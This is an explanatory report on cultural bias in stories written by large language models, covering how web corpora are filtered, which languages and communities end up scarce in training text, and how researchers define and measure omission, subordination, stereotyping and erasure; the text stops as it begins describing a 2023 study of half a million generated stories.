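# Cultural bias in stories written by large language models: who is missing from the training text, and how misrepresentation is measured

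## How a model comes to write a story, and what counts as misrepresentation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting one word after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people often ask them for stories. These stories are culturally biased if their characters, places and customs come disproportionately from some groups, or if they portray some groups' lives inaccurately. Researchers look for the source of this bias in the text a model learned from and in the later training that made it an assistant. They also have to decide what counts as a fault, since no story can include every group.

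### From web pages to a training corpus

A model learns to predict words from a body of text called its training corpus. Most companies keep their corpora private. Open models learn mainly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of snapshots of the web, along with more carefully chosen sources such as Wikipedia and books, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

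The Allen Institute for AI released the whole corpus and recipe for its Olmo 3 family of models, so Olmo 3 can serve as the worked example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting from 252.6 billion web documents gathered up to the end of 2024. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and any page in which a language classifier found no English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion.

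The team then applied a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which pages stay. It trained a classifier to score pages, using chatbot conversations and forum explanations as examples of good text and a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. It then drew more heavily on the high-scoring pages. In one illustration, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. The team also raised the share of science and software pages, because small trial models trained with more of them did better on tests of skills such as question answering, mathematics and coding. The final mix held 3.15 billion web documents.

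So a family's account of a wedding gets into this corpus if it contains some English, isn't a copy, and reads enough like a helpful answer. These filters affect which accounts are included even if nobody at the institute has a view about weddings. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify the definition of quality filters as one way developers' values enter a model without being stated. Audits of real corpora have measured whose writing such filters remove.

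### Learning to predict, then learning to please

A model is trained to predict the next word in the corpus. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given "so long and thanks for", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The training program compares this prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word slightly more probable. It does this trillions of times. The model picks up facts this way, and also habits. If "he" usually follows "The professor said that" in the corpus, the model learns to give "he" a high probability. It also learns whatever usually follows "The bride wore".

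A model at this stage continues text but is poor at following requests. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another, similar request. Developers address this in post-training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on many requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people or other models pick the better of two responses, and training makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less probable. A last stage rewards correct answers on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics.

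Training a model to do more than predict text also changes the stories it writes. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four successive versions of one Olmo model the openings of published short stories and compared the continuations with the human originals. One measure was how unevenly a story moves between topics, since human writers tend to dwell on something and then jump. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the plain predictor fell 8% short of human unevenness, the instruction-tuned version fell 15% short, and later versions fell further. The prompt format also changed between the first two versions, so part of that drop may not be due to training. The final version's continuations had lost over 90% of the difference in style between *New Yorker* fiction and amateur stories.

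The content also narrows, toward unusual details. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, each from a different developer, using minimal prompts such as "Tell me a story". Just over half of the stories included a lighthouse, and 26.5% included a character named Elias. The name appeared 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in contemporary English novels.

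The training text does not contain enough lighthouse keepers to explain how often models write about them. In the data for Olmo 3, which anyone can search, Hamilton and Mimno found that only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in post-training contained any of the 11 words most typical of the generated stories. The words were rarer still in the web text. A model's stories therefore don't reproduce the proportions of its training text, and a group that is scarce in the stories may not have been equally scarce in the data. Why such a small set of examples has so much influence is unknown. Hamilton and Mimno guess that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, leaving lighthouses as a safe subject, but they did not test this. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes part of the narrowing to "typicality bias", a preference for familiar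 text among the people who rate responses. If that is right, the stories models write depend partly on which text those raters found familiar.

### One request for a wedding

Suppose a user types "Tell me a story about a wedding". The software puts the developer's standing instructions before the request, splits all the text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and runs the lists through the network. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the response.

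The user left open the couple's names, the country, the religion and the plot. The model has to fill them in, because a story needs at least some of them. Weddings are especially demanding because they involve so many details. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), which covers cultural knowledge in several countries, lists the location, the food, the dowry, the clothes, the songs, the guests, the gifts and the customs before, during and after the ceremony as separate things to ask about.

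These choices also depend on each other, so a name chosen early can determine a wedding's religion, menu and guest list. Suppose the first words drawn are "Emily stood at the back of the chapel". "Emily" and "chapel" are now part of the context for everything that follows, which makes an organ and a white dress more probable, and a groom arriving on horseback with a brass band less probable.

The way names are drawn can skew the stories further. If names typical of three communities have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, software that always took the most probable name would give every wedding story a name typical of the first community. Usually the software draws at random, under a setting called temperature, T, which replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and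 0.02, so the third community's share of weddings falls from one in ten to about one in fifty, although the model is unchanged.

A request like this one, which does not say which group the characters belong to, is an open prompt. A request that names a group, such as "Tell me a story about a Nigerian wedding", is an identity prompt. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) argued that research on bias had relied too heavily on identity prompts, since ordinary users encounter bias without naming any group. Their prompts were only partly open. They asked for stories about an "American" doctor or student, which fixed the country but left race, gender and sexual orientation to the model.

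### Four kinds of misrepresentation

Researchers call the harm a story can do representational harm, to distinguish it from allocative harm, in which a person loses something material such as a job or a loan. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) argue that representational harm consists of changes in people's beliefs and feelings, and that outward behaviour is only evidence of it. Counting the characters in a story measures the text, but it can't show whether the story changed a reader's beliefs or feelings for the worse.

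Shieh and colleagues sorted the misrepresentation they found in stories from 2023 models into omission, subordination and stereotyping. Other researchers study erasure. A short invented passage from a wedding story illustrates each of these terms.

Omission means that a group appears less often in the stories than in a stated reference population. No single story can show it. There is nothing wrong with the sentence "Emily and James said their vows in the chapel where her parents had married." The omission becomes visible when someone reads a thousand wedding stories and finds that nearly all the couples resemble Emily and James.

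Subordination means that a group appears mainly in weaker roles. In the sentence "Lupe wept over the torn veil until Mrs. Whitfield showed her how to mend it," a woman with a Latina name is the one who needs help. One such sentence proves little, but if women named Lupe nearly always receive help and hardly ever give it, the stories show subordination.

A story might begin, "Priya had met the groom twice. Her father had settled the rest." Many marriages begin this way, and a good writer could make a good story of one. It becomes stereotyping when story after story about a bride named Priya has her father arrange the marriage.

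Erasure can occur even when a story gives people from a culture the leading roles and avoids stock traits. For example, a story about a Muslim couple might read: "Amina and Yusuf signed some papers with the imam. Then the real wedding could begin: the white dress, the cake, the first dance." In a Muslim marriage, the signing is part of the nikah, the contract that the couple enter before witnesses, and the nikah *is* the wedding. The passage erases its significance by reducing it to paperwork before the "real wedding."

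### Erasure in six parts

Erasure is the hardest of the four to define, because it concerns what a text leaves out or plays down, and every text leaves out almost everything. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with a six-part definition. An evaluator has to specify all six parts before claiming that erasure has occurred. Under this definition, a text erases a target when it plays the target down compared with an alternative text that draws on the same knowledge and does less to repeat an existing injustice.

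| Part | Meaning | In the story of Amina and Yusuf |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the text plays down | The nikah, as the act that marries the couple |
| Object of analysis | Where the evaluator looks | The story that the model returned |
| Background conditions | The unjust pattern that a text ought not to repeat | A history of treating Muslim marriages as less than real ones |
| Base knowledge | What the text should reflect | What happens at a nikah and what it means to the families |
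| Alternative | A text that reflects the same knowledge and repeats the pattern less | "Amina gave her consent before the witnesses, and her aunts began to cry. She was married." |
| De-emphasis | How the text falls short of the alternative | "Some papers" blurs the rite, and "the real wedding" shifts the weight to the party |

The moral judgment depends mostly on the background conditions, because without them nobody has grounds to call the alternative story better rather than just different. An evaluator would therefore have to document the history in the third row, for instance by showing that officials in a given country refused to give such marriages the same standing as a church wedding.

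Base knowledge is harder to establish for fiction than for news. Liu and colleagues' main example is a news summary stating that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", where a better summary would state that police officers shot and killed him. That summary can be checked against the original article. A request for a wedding story comes with no article, so people can disagree about what the story should have told its readers. Someone could also defend the fragment as it stands by saying that Amina may be a bride who finds the formalities dull and has been dreaming about the cake. The definition cannot rule out that reading, but it does make clear that the disagreement is over whether the alternative is better. An evaluator who never wrote an alternative down could not have that disagreement. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine earlier papers on erasure in language technology and found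 that most never stated an alternative, so they had to infer it from the measurements.

They also note that researchers tend to look for erasure as a pattern across many outputs, and urge them to consider cases where a single output is enough. The story of Amina and Yusuf may be such a case, which sets it apart from omission. The kinds of misrepresentation overlap, however. A stereotype erases the variety within a group, and some researchers count omission as a form of erasure.

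### Underrepresented compared with what?

"Underrepresented" has no meaning until someone names a comparison. Three are in use, and they can disagree about the same set of stories.

One way to measure misrepresentation is to compare the stories with a population. Shieh and colleagues compare the characters in their stories with the US census. A census is a natural choice for stories set in one country, but a different reference population can give a different result. Liu and colleagues question why a 2023 study of how often models name each country used the world's English speakers as its standard, rather than the people who use the model. Proportional representation may also not be the right goal. Under strict proportion, a community that makes up a thousandth of the population would get one of every thousand weddings in the stories, and some researchers hold that small groups need adequate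 coverage whatever their numbers.

Stories can also be compared with the training text, as in Hamilton and Mimno's search for Elias. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a country but appears in only 2% of the weddings in a corpus and 4% of the weddings in a model's stories. The stories underrepresent the group relative to the country but overrepresent it relative to the corpus. The comparison with the country helps judge whether the stories are fair, while the comparison with the corpus helps trace where any unfairness came from.

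The remaining comparison is between the stories and what members of the community would recognise as their own lives. A model can represent a group in the right numbers and still get every story about it wrong. If a tenth of the generated couples were Muslim and every story about them rushed through "some papers" to get to the cake, counting the couples would not reveal the problem. Chien and Danks consider it essential to involve people from affected communities in finding such harms, and add that deciding who counts as a stakeholder is itself a value judgement. TALES, a study that *Who is feared and who is protected?* summarises, built its catalogue of cultural errors with people who had lived experience of the cultures and spoke the languages.

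In a training corpus, text *about* a community is easily mistaken for text *by* it. An English-only filter like Olmo 3's keeps a British travel writer's account of a Yoruba wedding in Lagos but drops the one the bride's cousin wrote in Yoruba. A search of the filtered corpus for the word "Yoruba" would still turn up plenty of pages, and a model trained on them may learn a lot about how such a wedding looks to a visitor.

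Many researchers test a model's cultural knowledge with direct questions, such as what a nikah is, who attends and what the groom gives the bride, and the answers are easy to mark. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this intrinsic evaluation and argues that it covers only half of cultural competence, because people also need the skill of using what they know when they communicate. Stories test that skill. They also show whom a model treats as ordinary, which a question about the nikah can't show because it has already named the custom. Linguists use the term markedness for the contrast between a labelled case, such as "a Muslim wedding", and the unlabelled default, "a wedding". Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) based a method for measuring stereotypes on this contrast in *Marked Personas*. A model could answer every quiz question correctly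 and still write about a chapel wedding between an Emily and a James whenever the prompt leaves the details open. In *We Don’t Talk About That* (2024), Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found that dominant identities often served as the default in Swedish and English narratives generated by models.

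## Audits of the training text: whose writing is in it and whose is removed

The biggest gap in the training text is between languages. Tamil, Tagalog, Kinyarwanda and Guarani have far fewer web pages per speaker than English, Czech or Icelandic, and most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have almost no pages at all. Within English, the evidence is older and more mixed. Filters that developers used between 2019 and 2023 removed disproportionate amounts of text in African American and Hispanic-aligned English, text that mentions gay and lesbian people, and pages connected with Asia. One filter also gave slightly lower scores to writing from rural and less wealthy parts of the United States. These findings come from audits, in which researchers count what a corpus contains or run its filters on text whose authors they know something about.

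### Pages per speaker

Common Crawl publishes the share of its pages in each language. In *M-GATE*, a benchmark of grammar and translation, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) compare the shares from the March 2026 snapshot with the number of people who speak each of 30 languages. English has about 1.5 billion speakers, or 18.5% of a world population of 8.1 billion, but accounts for 41.06% of the pages, which is 2.2 times its share of people.

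| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of world population | Share of pages, March 2026 | Pages divided by speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 0.12% | 1.15% | 9.3 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.0046% | 0.038% | 8.3 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.0093% | 0.049% | 5.3 |
| English | 1,500 | 18.5% | 41.06% | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 13.6% | 4.99% | 0.37 |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.6% | 0.65% | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 85 | 1.05% | 0.049% | 0.05 |
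| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.16% | 0.003% | 0.02 |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.07% | 0.001% | 0.01 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.99% | 0.010% | 0.01 |

The number of speakers does not determine a language's share of pages. Basque and Tamil have the same share, although Tamil has over a hundred times as many speakers. Tagalog has 80 million speakers but about a hundredth of the share proportional to that number. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the Philippine internet being largely in English.

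The ratios at the bottom of the table are rough. Because the published share for Guarani, an Indigenous language of Paraguay and its neighbours, is rounded to 0.001%, its ratio could be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.02. Quechua, with about 7 million speakers across all its varieties, has a similar ratio. The software that labels the pages also misses some text in non-Latin scripts. Even at the high end of Guarani's range, English has over a hundred times as many pages per speaker.

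Estimates of Hindi's share of the web vary a great deal. *www state of multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts Hindi at 3.77% of all web pages but 0.75% of pages on the million most visited sites. Hindi has roughly 600 million speakers, or about 7.5% of the world's population, so the ratio of its web share to its population share would be 0.5 across the whole web and 0.1 on popular sites.

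Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl in over a thousand languages other than English. For comparison, they trained small test models on four earlier multilingual corpora. They wanted 30 billion tokens per language, a small fraction of the trillions used to train a large model. Only two of the four corpora had enough Hindi to reach that amount without heavy repetition, and none had enough Swahili.

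Common Crawl is also a skewed sample of the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI estimates that about 20% of pages are in English. The figures differ partly because W3Techs counts sites and OBDILCI counts pages, and OBDILCI's figures are partly estimates. But Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. One likely reason is that, according to Common Crawl, its crawler gives priority to addresses near the well-linked core of the web, so it is less likely to visit a site that few others link to, such as a village association's.

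Since October 2024, Common Crawl has asked volunteers to suggest web addresses in languages other than English. By an early count, 67 people had contributed about 4,700 addresses, while each crawl collects more than two billion pages.

The imbalance is greater in the datasets that people prepare and share. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* examined Hugging Face's language-tagged datasets, the largest public collection of its kind, in 2025 and 2026. English-only datasets made up 57.4% of the volume and 79.4% of all downloads. Arabic, which 4.1% of the world speaks, made up 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages and 0.2% of the dataset volume. The 0.2% is somewhat too low because multilingual datasets also contain Arabic. The English share of downloads had fallen to 67.6% in the latest month, so developers may be looking beyond English more than they used to.

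### Where the pages come from

An English page can come from Nigeria or Britain, so language shares don't show whose lives the text describes. Common Crawl also sorts its pages by the ending of their web address. In 2026, 29.7% of pages had European endings such as .de and .pl. Only 0.61% had African endings, up from 0.48% in 2019, though Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. Another 45% of pages had addresses ending in .com or .net and could come from anywhere, so the true African share is probably higher.

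Server locations look even more lopsided. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, audited C4, an English corpus that Google built from the April 2019 snapshot. They looked up where 175,000 of its pages were hosted and found 51.3% in the United States. For every 10,000 pages on American servers, there were 340 in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria. All four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. But this is weak evidence about where authors are from, because a Nigerian blogger may well rent space on an American server.

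People's descriptions of themselves are a better guide to where they are from than the location of a website's server. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million English-language websites that have a page describing their creator, and used software to extract the places those pages mention. India came third, ahead of Canada and Australia, so the server counts probably understate how much English text Indians write. The United States and the United Kingdom still accounted for most of the sites the software could place.

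When a language has few pages, one kind of institution can supply a large share of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media articles in FineWeb2 and found that they made up 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 6.8% in Khmer. Most came from outlets under government control. In Chinese the share was only 0.2%, because there is so much other text. The number of Uyghur pages therefore overstates how much Uyghurs have been able to say about their own lives.

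### Language identification

After collecting web pages, developers use software to identify the language of each one. For C4, Google kept a page only if the software gave it at least a 99% probability of being English. Lucy and colleagues found that a cutoff like this can also remove English text.

The researchers took one random page from each website in their dataset and ran it separately through ten filters from earlier models. Four filters identified language and six judged quality. For the filters that give scores, the researchers examined whose pages would be removed if a developer dropped roughly the lowest-scoring tenth, and whose would remain if a developer kept only the top tenth.

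One widely used language identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page connected with Eastern Asia as one connected with Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed a loose test for English. Subject matter explains part of this difference, since nearly 30% of the East Asian sites belonged to a cluster about products and equipment, and pages that list products score badly everywhere. But Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic.

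When the researchers read the paragraphs that the software had marked as not English, they found two causes. Some were in English but contained many local names. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or gave a translation. The researchers found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output.

Developers have since loosened the test. FineWeb, the English companion to FineWeb2, requires its classifier to be at least 65% confident that a page is in English, and Olmo 3's developers dropped only pages in which their classifier found no English. These rules should keep more bilingual pages.

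For smaller languages, the main difficulty is that pages are often labeled with the wrong language. English pages are so numerous that mislabeling even a tiny share of them can swamp a small language's corpus with English. Penedo and colleagues report that text from a larger related language sometimes makes up over 90% of a small language's supposed corpus. They searched each language's corpus for documents that contained none of its distinctive words. Such documents made up over 10% of the corpus in about a third of roughly 1,900 languages, and the team removed most of them. That rule was too strict for English-based pidgins, which share much of their vocabulary with English, so the team also kept pages whose web addresses indicated the right language.

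They also gave each language its own confidence cutoff, set at the median score of the pages labelled as that language minus one standard deviation, and kept between 0.3 and 0.9. In trial runs, models for Arabic and Russian did best with cutoffs above 0.8. The best cutoff for Swahili was about 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages. Some of those pages were surely junk or in other languages, but applying the usual cutoff of 0.5 or 0.7 to every language would have removed more Swahili than necessary.

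Language identification software remains a weak point. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues recruited over eighty volunteers to label web text in 109 language varieties, then tested eight identifiers on it. They concluded that existing tests overestimate accuracy on web pages for many languages. Developers often have only religious text to train these tools on, which prepares them poorly for web text such as blog comments. The team also used an English detector to clean its own data, and had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and Irish, among others, because the detector classified too many of their lines as English.

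These errors also make the software harder to improve, because text that it fails to recognise never reaches a corpus and so can't be used to train a better version. *CommonLID* has part of the same problem, since Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers to find the pages that their volunteers labelled.

### Word blocklists

To make C4, Google also deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions.

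The blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The deleted documents were therefore about three times as long, on average, as the ones that stayed. This is as expected, because a longer text has more chances to include a listed word. Fiction is particularly affected, since one swear word anywhere in a novel is enough to delete the whole book.

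Much of the deleted text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, while others concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

Dodge and colleagues then checked which identities the deleted pages mentioned. Of 22 sets of identity terms, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with deletion. In a hand check of 50 deleted documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the documents mentioning either word were sexual or offensive, so a developer who dropped the blocklist would restore more of those pages than harmless ones. Dodge and colleagues still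 recommend against blocklists, arguing that the presence of a word is a poor test of whether a page is offensive.

A statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets matched to census data, estimated each document's dialect of English. By these estimates, the blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were in white-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English.

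The removal rate implies that African American English made up only about 0.11% of documents even before the blocklist was applied. Most of the scarcity therefore came from what people publish on websites, what the crawler collects and what the other filters let through.

The measurement also has two weaknesses. The list includes a reclaimed racial term that some Black speakers use among themselves, and a model trained on tweets may treat the same word as a sign of African American English. If it does, the two measures overlap, and the 42% is partly a result of the method. The model also can't identify Black authors who write in standard English, as most people do on company websites and in newspapers, so the figure measures the removal of text in a dialect and is only indirect evidence of how much of the community's writing is removed.

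Newer pipelines tend to block pages by web address. Penedo and colleagues removed pages hosted on a list of adult sites but did not delete pages for containing particular words, so a news report on same-sex marriage should not be removed. They note that their tests did not measure bias or diversity, so it is unknown how the address list affects pages by and about sexual minorities.

### Quality filters

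A classifier like the one behind Olmo 3 favours pages that resemble its examples of good text, so the choice of examples matters enormously.

OpenAI built its 2020 model, GPT-3, using Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines who writes such text. In an open copy of the Reddit-based collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest suppliers were British and American news outlets. The ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often are seven US presidents, two central figures in Christianity and Queen Victoria.

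They then rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and tested it on American high school newspapers. These suited the test because the articles all belong to one genre and each school has a postcode that researchers can match to census data. The collection held 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, 968 of which had enough information for the main analysis.

Schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas got higher scores, though each effect was small on its own. A one-point rise in a school's average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was associated with 14 percentage points more urban residents in the county, 17 percentage points more adults with degrees, or a doubling of home values.

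The effects of these factors add up. For example, suppose one school is in a fully urban county, in a neighbourhood where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another school of the same size is in a fully rural county, where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $200,000. The predicted gap between their scores is 0.069 × 1 + 0.059 × 0.4 + 0.010 × 2 = 0.113, or about 11 points, of which rural location contributes 7. But all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural schools score well.

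Subject matter made a much larger difference. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles about Christmas, dresses and holidays scored 6 points lower than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by another 5 points. The filter would therefore give a low score to a student's account of the clothes and menu at a cousin's wedding.

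High scores didn't reflect accuracy either. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets.

Lucy and colleagues found the same dependence on subject across a much wider range of people. They extracted 780 roles, such as "teacher" or "mother", from people's descriptions of themselves. Under a filter trained to recognise Wikipedia-like text, wedding planners had the highest removal rate, losing 21% of their pages when the filter removed 10% overall. People who called themselves "momma" or "mama" lost about the same share. Composers and conductors had over 30% of their pages in the top tenth of the filter's scores.

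Filters for English text also favoured some ways of life over others. For each of the roles "christian", "catholic", "missionary" and "youth pastor", around 30% of pages scored in the top tenth under the language identifier fastText, among the highest shares for any role. This is probably because church websites contain a lot of continuous English prose, while shops list products. Keeping only the highest-scoring pages would still tilt a corpus towards Christian life.

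Some results suggest that the filters don't simply favour the powerful. Nearly all the filters kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, even on the same topic. Classifier-type filters favoured higher-prestige occupations, but only slightly. Lucy and colleagues ran each filter separately, whereas developers use several in a row, so the study's removal rates don't describe any actual corpus.

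Olmo 3's filter selects text that reads like a helpful answer, so a preference for Wikipedia's subjects may not carry over to it. The older studies did not test filters of this kind.

### What a newer multilingual corpus contains

Penedo and colleagues instead judged quality by rules about features such as length, repetition and punctuation. They adjusted the limits for each language, because a word-length limit that works for German makes no sense for Chinese. They set several of these limits by measuring each language's Wikipedia, or a smaller reference collection if the language had none. Wikipedia is therefore still the standard, though now for the form of the text. It isn't always a good standard, because in some languages it contained so much English that the team's automatically generated list of common words was partly in English.

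Coverage of people in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, depends on which volunteers do the work. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) reports that English is listed as a language for 29.8% of the people in the database, Czech for 7.4%, Hindi for 0.17% and Swahili for 0.06%. Diligent volunteers probably account for part of the Czech figure.

FineWeb2 is an improvement for mid-sized languages. Small models trained on it beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages tested. Smaller languages have much less text. The corpus covers 1,868 language-script combinations, but only 474 have more than 1,000 documents and only 203 have at least 10,000. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which compares multilingual corpora, classes 1,794 of the 1,915 languages in one version of FineWeb2 as very low-resource.

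The small collections are also uniform. In 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations, over half of the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. For stories, this may matter more than the small totals, because scripture and encyclopedia entries contain little about local customs, such as how people tease a bridegroom. In many languages, the longest narrative available to a model is likely to be translated scripture, and the descriptions of local places are likely to be encyclopedia entries.

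### Novels, and stories that nobody wrote down

Books supply long, finished stories, so their selection could affect a model's fiction more than their share of the training text suggests. Developers have said little about the books they use. Dodge and colleagues report that books made up 16% of GPT-3's training mix. OpenAI never identified the collections they came from.

The best-known open collection is BookCorpus, a set of 7,185 self-published novels that Google used to train its language model BERT. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent audited it in 2021, and Gururangan and colleagues cite the audit's criticism of its copyright violations, poor quality control and unbalanced contents. Self-published novels come from outside the publishing industry, but their writers still need to write in English, have time for a novel and know about the website where these novels were published.

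Books3, a later and far larger collection, apparently came from a file of hundreds of thousands of pirated e-books. A preliminary look by Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common authors were American and British and wrote mainly romance, mysteries and children's books. This finding isn't based on a full audit of authors, so it can't show what percentage come from any particular community.

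Gururangan and colleagues ran the GPT-3 filter on books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, a major American award, and found that the poetry and plays scored lower than the non-fiction and novels, and also lower than fan fiction. A filter of this kind therefore works against cultures whose most admired writing is verse or drama.

Old books from libraries and archives could fill some gaps and avoid many copyright problems, but they are skewed in a different way. Gururangan and colleagues cite historians' findings that archives have favoured the voices of colonisers over those of the people they colonised. An archive is much more likely, for example, to hold a nineteenth-century official's report on a wedding in Bengal than the bride's account of it.

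Many communities have kept their stories by telling them. A tale that a grandmother performs at a wedding, changing it to suit the guests, can enter the training text only if someone records it, transcribes it and puts it online. This work takes money and a standard way of writing the language. The person who does it is often an outsider, who may also decide which tales are worth keeping. The corpus then contains one fixed version of the tale, without the teller's voice or the audience.

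Oral stories that never appeared on a web page can't be measured by counting pages. The closest evidence comes from less extreme cases, where people share what they know online but not mainly in prose. Lucy and colleagues found that a common set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 42% of the pages of jewellery designers but only 16% of those of hypnotherapists. The designers' sites probably relied on pictures.

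### From a share of text to a story

The leading laboratories keep their training text private, so outsiders cannot repeat these counts for the models most people use. The best available evidence connecting the audited text to those models is indirect. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had used filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Current commercial models may also be trained on licensed books, transcripts and text generated by other models, in proportions that only their developers know.

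A share of pages also doesn't show what the pages contain. Dodge and colleagues found that the largest single source of text in C4 was Google's patent site, which includes machine translations of foreign patents. A Japanese patent adds to the text from Japan but has no information about customs such as weddings. They also counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention certain groups. Of these words, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs with "Jewish", compared with 65.7% in paragraphs with "Arab". Articles from Al Jazeera showed no gap. So even plentiful text about a group can portray it unfavorably, depending on who wrote it.

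The amount of training text in a language is a good predictor of a model's skill in it. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. On this logarithmic scale, raising a language's share from 0.001% to 0.01% improves translation about as much as raising it from 1% to 10%. Modest additions could therefore help the smallest languages a lot, and the gap between smaller and larger languages has been narrowing with newer models.

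Who appears in a story is a separate question, as Hamilton and Mimno showed with lighthouse keepers. Only experiments that change the training text can establish how much its proportions matter. Communities don't always want more of their writing included, and Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather keep theirs out of these models altogether.

The table below gives the evidence for each community and how far it can be trusted.

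| Community | Main evidence of scarcity or removal | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of lower-resourced languages | In March 2026, Tamil had about 5% and Kinyarwanda about 2% of a proportional share of pages (Burkert and colleagues); most languages in FineWeb2 have under a thousand documents (Penedo and colleagues) | Strong. Recent, direct counts, although mislabelled pages blur the smallest languages |
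| Indigenous peoples | Guarani and Quechua each had about 1% of a proportional share (Burkert and colleagues) | Strong for the languages, weak for the people, since the counts miss Indigenous authors who write in English or Spanish |
| Speakers of minority dialects | A blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% in white-aligned English (Dodge and colleagues) | Moderate. A large difference, but in one corpus from 2019, with software guessing the dialect |
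| Sexual minorities | Words for sexual orientation had the strongest link to deletion by the same blocklist (Dodge and colleagues) | Moderate for that corpus, unknown for newer ones that block by address |
| Rural regions | A fully rural county lowered a school newspaper's average score by about 7 points out of 100 (Gururangan and colleagues) | Moderate for the GPT-3 filter in the United States, and untested elsewhere |
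| Oral cultures | Bible and Wikipedia sites supply most of the text in 1,320 combinations of language and script (Penedo and colleagues) | Weak. The loss is very plausible, but the evidence is indirect |

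## Counting characters in stories set in the United States

Researchers can measure who appears in a model's stories by generating many stories and counting the characters. Shieh and colleagues did this in 2023 with five widely used models and stories set in the United States. Most characters had names common among White Americans, while names such as Maria, Juan and Priya appeared mainly for characters who needed help. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the results don't describe current ones, but other researchers still use the method and the stories. The direction of the findings holds up fairly well under scrutiny, though the most extreme ratios mean less than they seem to.

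### Half a million short stories

From August to November 2023, the researchers sent 100 prompts to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, PaLM 2 and a small version of Llama 2. They collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each model, or 500,000 in all, using the default settings. Each prompt asked for at most 100 words.

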